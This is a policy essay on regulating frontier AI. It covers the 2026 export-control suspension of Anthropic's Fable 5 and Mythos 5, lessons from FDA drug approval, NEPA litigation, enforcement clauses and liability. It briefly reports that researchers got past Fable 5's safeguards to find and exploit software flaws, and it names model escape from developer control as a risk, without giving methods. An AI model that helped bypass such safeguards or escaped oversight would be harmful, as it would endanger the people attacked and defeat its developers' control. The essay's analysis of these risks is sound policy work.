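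Critics use "procedural fetishism" to mean relying on audits, impact assessments and transparency instead of deciding what companies may not do. Procedure appeals to politicians and judges because it lets them appear neutral and avoid deciding whether a practice should be legal. It appeals to companies because people tend to judge a decision's fairness by how it was made, so a visible process can make a harmful policy acceptable. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, reviews individual decisions about content but not the company's overall policies. Under some laws, procedure also protects companies from liability, as when an American company avoids liability for its use of data by describing that use in a privacy policy.

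Bednarz and Zalnieriute accept that safeguards can make automated decisions more accurate and consistent, but they also want substantive limits, including prohibitions, an international treaty on data privacy, and the taxation and break-up of AI companies. Their criticism fits SB 53 fairly well, since developers write the safety frameworks that the law requires them to follow. It is less clear that disclosure distracted California's legislators from stronger rules, because they had already passed SB 1047.

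Frazier thinks such duties burden companies too much, while Bednarz and Zalnieriute think they don't constrain companies enough. Both can be right about the same assessment, because the paperwork can overburden a small company without restraining a large one.

If nobody reads a developer's assessment, the developer has little reason to go beyond a checklist. If opponents can challenge it in court, the developer will write for a judge, as agencies do under NEPA. An assessment is most useful when a competent official reads it and can test its claims and act on its findings. The European Commission has these powers under the EU AI Act, whereas California's officials cannot stop a release based on an assessment.

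### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can stop an AI model when almost no procedure binds the regulator. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking, and had offered a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21pm on 12 June, days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

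Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. He said the order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

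Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence services. Both uses were new, because the department had never claimed that an AI model was itself subject to export control, or that giving someone access to a model counted as exporting it. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

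The letter did not explain the danger. According to Mondaq, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

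A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, claiming that its handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House official, pointed out that the order could exclude every non-American living in the United States.

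Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

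Lutnick's word "approve" matters because the executive order issued ten days before the suspension had made federal review of new models voluntary. Export law still let one department require one company to get approval. The episode may also have influenced other developers. Mondaq reports that on 26 June another company limited the release of its new models to a small group at the government's request.

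### Which procedures would have protected Anthropic and its users

Notice and comment would have been useless here. If the danger was real, the government could not wait months to act, and attackers might have learned from a public consultation how to bypass the safeguards. A longer impact assessment would not have helped much either, because the dispute was about a method of misuse discovered after release.

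Written reasons would have helped more. Officials could have sent them to Anthropic in confidence on the same day, with a demonstration of the problem. The company could then have fixed the fault or shown that the government was mistaken. Reasons would also have made it easier to detect a bad motive. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let it use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nothing in the public record proves that this dispute caused the order, but outsiders could not rule it out because the letter gave no reasons.

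With a published standard, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. The company says its safeguards went through thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US government. That cooperation did not protect it, because no rule defined what result was good enough or what new evidence would justify reopening the question.

The order could also have expired after, say, ten days unless officials renewed it with evidence. This would have let the government act at once while requiring it to justify a longer suspension. An early hearing before an independent official would have served the same purpose, and the official could have considered whether a narrower restriction was enough.

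Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in favourable procedures, but these four conditions would also protect its customers and the public from arbitrary decisions.

Bagley's argument is weakest in a case like this. He relies partly on Congress and the president to restrain agencies that have few legal procedures to follow, but the president is unlikely to check an order from his own administration. Courts might not check it either, since Bagley cites research showing that judges depart from their usual standards in military and wartime cases. If judges deferred similarly on an AI export order, a right to sue would add little unless the statute also required officials to produce their evidence and gave the court a deadline for ruling.

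## Approval before release: what the case against slow drug approval shows

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 after the public had begun to use it. Under an approval requirement, Anthropic could not have released the model until officials agreed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces such a rule for drug companies in the United States. Its critics argue that the agency's caution leads to deaths, and opponents of AI licensing have borrowed this argument. The argument has better evidence than most claims about vetocracy, but much of that evidence concerns features of drug approval that an AI rule need not copy.

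### Why a regulator may ask for too much evidence

A regulator can approve a harmful product or reject a beneficial one, and the public blames it more for the first error. When an approved drug injures people, the victims know what injured them, and journalists and members of Congress ask who let it through. Someone who dies while a useful drug is under review rarely learns that it would have helped. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore demand more evidence than patients would.

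Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the people who die waiting for drugs to be approved an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions. The FDA first approved it three years after Europe did, and took about another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. The newsletter cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers killed thousands of people a year. The people waiting are sometimes visible, as in 1988, when more than a thousand AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments.

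Frances Kelsey's career shows how the incentives work. She was the FDA officer reviewing thalidomide, a sedative, when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her an award for keeping it off the American market. But the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug. Kelsey was still reviewing it, and the agency might well have approved it. The public could see that her delay had prevented a disaster. If an official's delay had kept a good drug from patients, the public would not have noticed the official or the patients.

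This argument implies that a regulator will lean towards delay, but not by how much. To measure the harm from that delay, someone has to estimate how many useful drugs never appeared.

### New drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could block it only if the company had not adequately shown it was safe. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, which had been the bill's sponsors' original aim.

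Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs containing a chemical compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he fitted a statistical model to the 15 years up to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

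He then compared the value of the missing drugs, which he inferred from what people had paid for earlier ones, with the money no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. The net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. He thought the amendments had hardly improved the quality of new drugs, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

Peltzman's study met a hostile reception at a Senate hearing but soon influenced officials. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile of him, the FDA began to concede that a "drug lag" existed, and the president's economic report for 1975 cited his figures in calling for reform.

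The size of the effect is open to dispute. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier fall and predicts a recovery afterwards, but a model fitted to 15 observations can match the past closely and still forecast badly. Thalidomide might also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law.

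Peltzman's comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because British companies could draw on the same science. In 1960–61, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, and in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% shortfall his model implies for roughly the same years. He thinks the British figure understates the damage, because American law also discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States. But part of the decline may have had nothing to do with the law.

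Peltzman's claim that drug quality barely improved is also weaker than it sounds. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs that were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. They made up 16 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman discounts this halving because a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. He adds that, in money terms, waste equaled about a third of the benefit of new drugs in both periods. The FDA may have become somewhat better at screening out poor drugs, but probably not by enough to make up for the loss of new drugs.

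Peltzman's article measures the cost of making companies prove that a product works, with no deadline for the regulator. It does not estimate the amendments' effect on safety, which is what matters most for AI. Nobody proposes that AI developers should prove their models useful before selling them. The system Peltzman used as his favourable baseline already let officials block an unsafe drug before it went on sale if they acted in time.

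### When approval is worth the risk

The two errors can be put on one scale. Let *p* be the probability that a product is safe, *B* the benefit if it is, and *L* the loss if it is not. A regulator should approve the product when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *L* / (*B* + *L*). The larger the possible loss compared with the benefit, the surer the regulator has to be.

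Suppose a patient has a fatal illness and one year to live. A new treatment has an 80% chance of adding four years and a 20% chance of killing the patient at once. The expected gain is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 years, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 years. The patient should take the treatment, even if the chance that it is safe were only a little above 20%.

Suppose the treatment cannot hurt the patient but has the same 20% chance of giving a fatal infection to a bystander, who would otherwise live another 40 years. The expected loss rises to 8 years. The regulator should refuse the treatment unless the chance of safety is above 91%.

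The regulator could also order a test before deciding. Assume the test catches nine in ten dangerous treatments but fails one in ten safe ones.

| Expected result, in years of life | Harm falls on the patient | Harm falls on a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Approve without a test | +3.0 | −4.8 |
| Approve only if it passes the test | +2.86 | +2.08 |

Compulsory testing makes the patient slightly worse off, even if it takes no time, because they lose more from the safe treatments it wrongly blocks than they gain from avoiding the dangerous ones it catches. When the danger falls on a bystander, the same test is well worth having, because if a treatment passes, the regulator can approve it, whereas it should refuse the treatment without the test.

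The arithmetic also leaves out that the bystander has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the treatment. If the bystander would lose only ten years to the infection, the expected loss would be 2 years, and the rule would favour approval anyway. The patient and the seller would go ahead in every version of the example if the decision were left to them. The case for letting patients decide for themselves therefore does not carry over to products that endanger other people.

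Real decisions are more complicated, partly because people still want a product after it is refused. Patients may turn to an untested remedy, and people denied one AI model may use another that nobody has reviewed. Refusal then prevents less harm than the formula suggests.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) applied this reasoning to clinical trials. The usual statistical standard gives a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A looser standard would let through more useless drugs but reject fewer useful ones. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to estimate the harm from each kind of error, and calculated the standard that would minimise total expected harm for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

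For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, the best false approval rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, below the usual limit. So the FDA's single standard was too cautious for some diseases and too lax for others. This supports the complaint about slow approval where patients have little to lose, but not a general presumption against asking for evidence.

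A similar calculation for frontier AI would be much harder. Medicine has mortality statistics, long experience of how often experimental drugs fail, and trials with known error rates. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a new model will enable a disaster, or how often a safety test will miss the danger. Two people can still use the formula to find which assumption they disagree about, but they would need other evidence to settle the disagreement.

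### Operation Warp Speed

Approval can also become faster without the regulator accepting much more risk. Vaccine companies usually finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and they build up production only once they expect approval, because most candidates fail. Under Operation Warp Speed, the federal government paid for manufacturing or ordered doses in advance, so companies could make vaccines during the trials. The companies also overlapped stages of testing.

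The final Covid vaccine trials stayed large, and Moderna's enrolled about 30,000 people. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. It accepted a shorter follow-up than usual, about two months for the typical participant. But most of the time saved came from the government taking the financial risk of paying for doses before the trials ended. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have had to throw those doses away, and no patient outside the trial would have received them.

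The programme therefore gives abundance writers a better approach to AI review than abolishing it. Government could pay for testers, computing power and secure facilities in advance, and start evaluating a model during its development, so that most of the work is done by the time the developer is ready to release it. But vaccine trials had a clear question to answer, whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, and money and parallel work cannot speed up a safety test that nobody has yet designed.

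### How a frontier model differs from a drug

| | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly patients, who can consent | Users, but also people who never used it |
| Accepted test | A controlled trial with a stated outcome | Tests of particular abilities, with no agreed pass mark |
| Change after approval | Little, since the compound stays the same | Frequent updates |
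| Risk before release | To trial volunteers, under FDA supervision | From internal use, theft or escape |
| Recall | Sales can stop, but doses already taken remain taken | A hosted model can be switched off, but downloaded copies cannot |

**Who bears the harm.** The patient usually takes most of the risk of a drug, though some drugs also affect other people, as when overuse of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria. The worst dangers of a frontier model fall on people other than its user, so it resembles a treatment that endangers bystanders. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier 2026) cites evaluations by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model would have let an attacker with little skill carry out extensive cyberattacks. The victims would include hospitals and water systems that had never used either model.

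The benefits also spread further than a drug's, as Out of Control emphasises. A general-purpose model may help with medical diagnosis, drug discovery and cyber defence, so a delay could slow progress across the economy. Both *B* and *L* are larger than for most drugs, and pointing to only one of them does not show whether approval is worthwhile. The case for approval also depends on which danger a rule addresses. A user who gets bad advice on cooking or investing is closer to the consenting patient, and an approval requirement for that kind of harm would be hard to justify.

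Frazier argues that simulations like the Institute's give a fairly reliable indication of what people could do with a model. But they are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite long testing beforehand. No current test can therefore meet a "proven safe" standard, and officials who applied one strictly would never approve a model. A rule that blocks models with a specified ability, such as writing working attacks on well-defended systems, gives testers something to look for.

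**Changes after approval.** According to a 2023 R Street Institute article opposing an "FDA for algorithms", developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment could be out of date before anyone finished it. This objection would be close to decisive if every update needed approval. A rule that covered only large changes would have to define them, and developers might split one big improvement into several small ones.

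Drug regulation also had to address risk before release. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, but Peltzman recounts that the manufacturer had already distributed it to some doctors for experimental use, with little supervision. Congress responded by extending the FDA's authority to clinical trials. An AI rule that applies only at release would leave the same gap, because developers use new models internally for months before release, including to build the next ones.

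Some proposals would make developers evaluate a model before using it for that work. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, considers this more practical than banning self-improving AI, since it is unclear what such a ban would cover. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. Requiring approval at this stage would also interfere more with a company's daily work than anything the FDA does to a finished drug.

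An AI model can be easier to recall than a drug. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer, whereas a drug company cannot remove a pill that someone has swallowed. When recall is fast and harm builds slowly, releasing a model and watching it closely may work better than a long review beforehand. But recall does not help once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the model has contributed to a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for licensing mainly because no insurance or compensation fund could make up for such a catastrophe.

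### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an AI regulator modelled on the FDA gained attention in Washington in 2023 and reached the Trump White House in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order for AI systems that might create security vulnerabilities. He said they would be "released into the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Attack of the Fanboy, citing Politico. This alarmed the technology industry, and Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, went on social media to reassure it.

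The draft order differed from what Hassett had described. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), it asked developers for 90 days' access to their most advanced models before launch, but participation was voluntary and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It also gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator. President Trump nonetheless called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken with him in the hours before.

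The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to a maximum of 30. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also expected the review to cover only models with a large jump in cyber abilities. A month later, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

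These events complicate the claim that a regulator gets no blame for false rejections. Delaying an AI model has an obvious victim, its developer, who may be able to call the president. Politicians also fear blame for letting China catch up. An AI regulator could therefore face more pressure to approve a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that pressure to restrict a model can also build once officials focus on a particular danger.

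The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has studied what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It attributes the FDA's power to the agency's control of entry to the market. A company that cannot sell a drug without approval has a strong reason to produce the evidence the agency wants, whereas the largest AI companies can treat fines as a minor expense. The FDA can also bar people who break the rules from the industry and stop suspect imports at the border.

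The Institute is cautious about copying the FDA's approach for AI. The FDA's authority begins when a company wants to market a drug, but it is less clear when an AI system enters the market. If developing a system for internal use counts, companies like Walmart would be treated as AI companies. The Institute also doubts that computing power is a good way to choose which models to regulate, because risk depends heavily on how people use them. It expects lawsuits too, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to state an AI regulator's powers clearly.

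The AI Now Institute is also concerned about regulatory capture, and here it partly agrees with the FDA's free-market critics. By one estimate it cites, fees from drug companies pay for 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates the use of these fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. The institute thinks this gives the industry leverage over its own regulator. But critics of slow approval want deadlines and the staff to meet them. An AI regulator could avoid some of this conflict if Congress paid for the reviewers and set the deadlines itself.

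R Street argued in a 2023 article that there is no single body of expertise for an AI agency to hold, because knowledge of how AI affects transport, policing or medicine already exists in the agencies responsible for those fields. It said a regulator of all AI would need to duplicate those agencies and would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. This is a strong argument against the broad agency that some senators discussed in 2023, but a much weaker one against a review limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which requires specialists whom a transport or consumer agency has little reason to employ.

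The article's second objection is that established AI companies would help write the rules and use them to burden smaller competitors. It adds that formal audits would create "several veto points" for opponents of AI, though that depends on whether the law lets outsiders use an audit to stop a release. The objection about established companies is harder to answer, but it also applies to voluntary review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules for voluntary review, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A published rule would at least let small developers see the requirements.

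Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, goes further, although he writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes FDA-style approval. He calls the federal review "a licensing system in disguise", citing the Fable 5 suspension and OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. He argues that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds and give companies a way to challenge its decisions. He wants Congress to pass a narrow law covering only significant risks. Refusing to create an approval requirement did not prevent officials from blocking models, and it left companies with fewer protections when they did.

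Members of Congress have since offered several bills, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*. One of those bills and a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress show why it matters what happens when officials are unsure. Anthropic's draft would leave a model on the market unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to stop it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft thus reverses Hassett's "proven safe" standard by requiring the government to prove danger.

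The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require a review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, and would need a new review only after substantial modifications. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

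That last provision makes the bill more like the drug law before 1962 than the law that replaced it. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year under the earlier law, so Peltzman's findings are a poor argument against a safety review with a fixed deadline. The risk in such a system is false approval. If the NSA had too few testers to finish in 60 days, a dangerous model could reach the public without anyone having decided to allow it.

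## Who may sue, and what a lawsuit can stop

Judges often review controversial decisions by American agencies. Abundance writers blame lawsuits for much of the delay in American construction, and a safety review for AI could attract the same kind of suit. Some lawsuits stop a project before it starts, while others make a company pay for harm it has already caused. Some legal scholars would rather rely on payment after harm than on approval beforehand.

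### Adversarial legalism

In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), Kagan describes a style of government that makes and carries out much of its policy through lawyers and litigation. The parties control the process by choosing when to sue, gathering the evidence and framing the arguments. Kagan contrasts this with bureaucratic legalism, in which officials apply written rules and outsiders have few chances to interrupt them. He thinks the American style arose because the public wanted protection from more and more kinds of harm but did not trust any official with the power to provide it. Congress therefore created legal rights and left private parties to enforce many of them in court.

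Kagan credits this system with letting outsiders challenge powerful institutions, but he objects that its cost and unpredictability allow someone with a weak case to win concessions by threatening delay. One of his examples is the Port of Oakland's harbour. Klein and Thompson trace the habit of suing government to Ralph Nader's generation of public-interest lawyers, who sued to improve it.

Under these categories, an agency that licenses AI models practises bureaucratic legalism, whereas leaving victims to sue AI companies is adversarial legalism. Anyone who opposes an AI licence because of what lawsuits did to railways should therefore ask whether outsiders could challenge the licence in court.

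### How NEPA lawsuits cause delay

The Breakthrough Institute is an environmental think tank that wants faster permitting. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 cases in federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. NGOs brought 72% of the challenges, and ten organisations brought 35% of those. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal.

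The Breakthrough Institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds trial courts and covers more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. In 26% of rulings, the court found a legal flaw and made the agency revise or redo its analysis.

One of these cases concerned the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to treat about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group from Montana sued in September 2013, arguing that the agency had not properly considered the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 the court agreed and halted the project until the agency supplied more analysis. The court lifted the order in March 2018, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site before substantial work had begun. The Institute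 concedes that nobody can tell how much the project would have helped. The court's order accounts for only thirteen months of the delay, which suggests that an unresolved lawsuit can delay a public project even when no judge has stopped it.

In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), the law professor Eric Biber criticises the Institute's conclusions. The data cover only projects that somebody sued over, and only cases that produced a ruling in a legal database. Cases that settle may end sooner, so the figures may overstate the usual delay. Biber also argues that a low success rate does not show that most suits are frivolous. Agencies may settle the cases they expect to lose, and the threat of a suit may improve projects that nobody challenges.

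Estimates of how often opponents sue also vary widely. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. But *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reports challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed a full environmental impact statement. Both can be right, because full statements make up only about 1% of NEPA reviews. If a law ever subjected frontier models to a review that outsiders could challenge, the wind farm figure would be the better guide, since a new model is a large and controversial project.

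### What *Seven County* changed

The Supreme Court tried to limit this litigation in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which it decided 8–0 in May 2025. Federal officials had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the study had not sufficiently examined the drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The justices reversed that ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces at length.

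Judges must now defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, and the agency need not study the effects of separate projects. The remedy for a flawed study may matter even more. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* criticises courts for cancelling, by default, decisions that rested on flawed studies. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the justices recognised that a court can send the study back for more work and leave the approval in place.

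Lower courts have followed *Seven County*. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined dozens of rulings that applied the decision and found that agencies won over 80% of them. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, found that agencies won 92% of 13 appeals after the decision. Agencies were already winning most cases, so these figures show a modest change in who wins. They do not show whether lawsuits now end sooner. WilmerHale expects plaintiffs to turn to other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the ruling still leaves room for meaningful review, because agencies must reasonably explain their decisions.

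*NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) recounts that early impact statements typically ran to fewer than ten pages, until an appeals court held that plaintiffs could sue over them. *Seven County* came more than fifty years after that ruling.

### Which lawsuits the critique reaches

The NEPA evidence concerns lawsuits that ask a judge to stop a project before it begins. The plaintiff can benefit from delay alone, while most of the harm from delay falls on other people. If an AI law let advocacy groups or competitors ask a court to block a release because of a poor risk assessment, the vetocracy critique would fully apply to it.

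A suit for damages starts after someone has been harmed. The developer needs no permission to release its model and can usually keep selling it while the case proceeds. The suit can still be slow, expensive and unpredictable. Kagan's complaint therefore applies, but Fukuyama's does not, because the plaintiff has no veto. The remaining worry is that companies will hold back useful products for fear of what a jury might award.

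The vetocracy critique applies even less to whistleblower suits. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets an employee who works on safety risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that relief is limited to injunctions and legal fees. Such a suit cannot stop a model, although the employee's information may lead an official to act. After the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball suggested whistleblower protection as one of several smaller measures that the two sides might agree on, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

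### Five enforcement clauses

The table compares who could sue under each law. SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The AI LEAD Act is a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability, the law on defective goods, to AI systems nationwide.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who may sue | For what | What a successful plaintiff can get |
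|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Any violation, including an unreasonably risky release | Penalties tied to training cost, damages, and an order stopping the model |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Missing or false reports, or breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation; for employees, an injunction and legal fees |
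| RAISE Act as amended, New York (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Attorney General | Similar failures | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| SB 243, California (in force since January 2026) | Anyone injured by a violation | Failures such as having no protocol for suicidal users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; an injunction; legal fees |
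| AI LEAD Act, United States (introduced 2025, not enacted) | Federal and state attorneys general; people who suffer harm | Harm from defects such as unsafe design or missing warnings | Chiefly damages |

SB 1047 would have had by far the heaviest penalties for frontier developers. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a clause allowing penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can incur it.

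SB 243 is the only one of the three enacted laws that lets an injured member of the public sue. The plaintiff can ask for an injunction, which makes SB 243 the closest of the three to NEPA in that respect. But the violation must have caused the injury, and a judge can check most of the law's duties, such as telling a child that the chatbot is artificial, against what the company did. A court would therefore have less reason to order years of further study.

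The larger risk under SB 243 is the combined damages from many users' claims. If 100,000 users could each prove an injury from one violation, the minimum damages would be $100 million. A chatbot company could owe far more for omitting a warning than a frontier developer would owe California for ignoring its own plan to prevent a catastrophe. Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data also set a fixed sum per violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints, and in 2024 the legislature amended the law to limit such claims.

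SB 53 creates no private right of action, but developers can still face some private suits. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. SB 53 leaves that duty in place and might make it easier to enforce, since a victim could cite a developer's breach of its published framework as evidence of carelessness. A plaintiff might also use California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money through an unlawful business practice ask for an injunction. Courts would have to decide whether SB 53's enforcement clause leaves room for such a claim. A drafter who wanted to prevent private injunctions could add a sentence ruling them out.

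### Liability in place of approval

Under liability, a developer would decide whether to release a model and would pay if the model did harm. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, and it costs little to administer when accidents are rare. It works badly when the company could not pay for the harm, or when victims could not identify or successfully sue the company responsible.

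Frontier AI has features from both halves of this list. The developer understands its model better than any official, and liability would not delay a release. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to consider the other $9 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

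Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster when they cause a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The victims of the smaller accident would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages based on the larger risk. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases. He would also hold developers liable for some dangerous activities even if they had taken reasonable care.

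A simple version of the calculation shows how this would work. Let *q* be the probability that a model causes the disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *r* the probability that the model first causes a smaller accident for which a victim wins in court. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the disaster, the punitive award should be

(*q* × *H*) / *r*.

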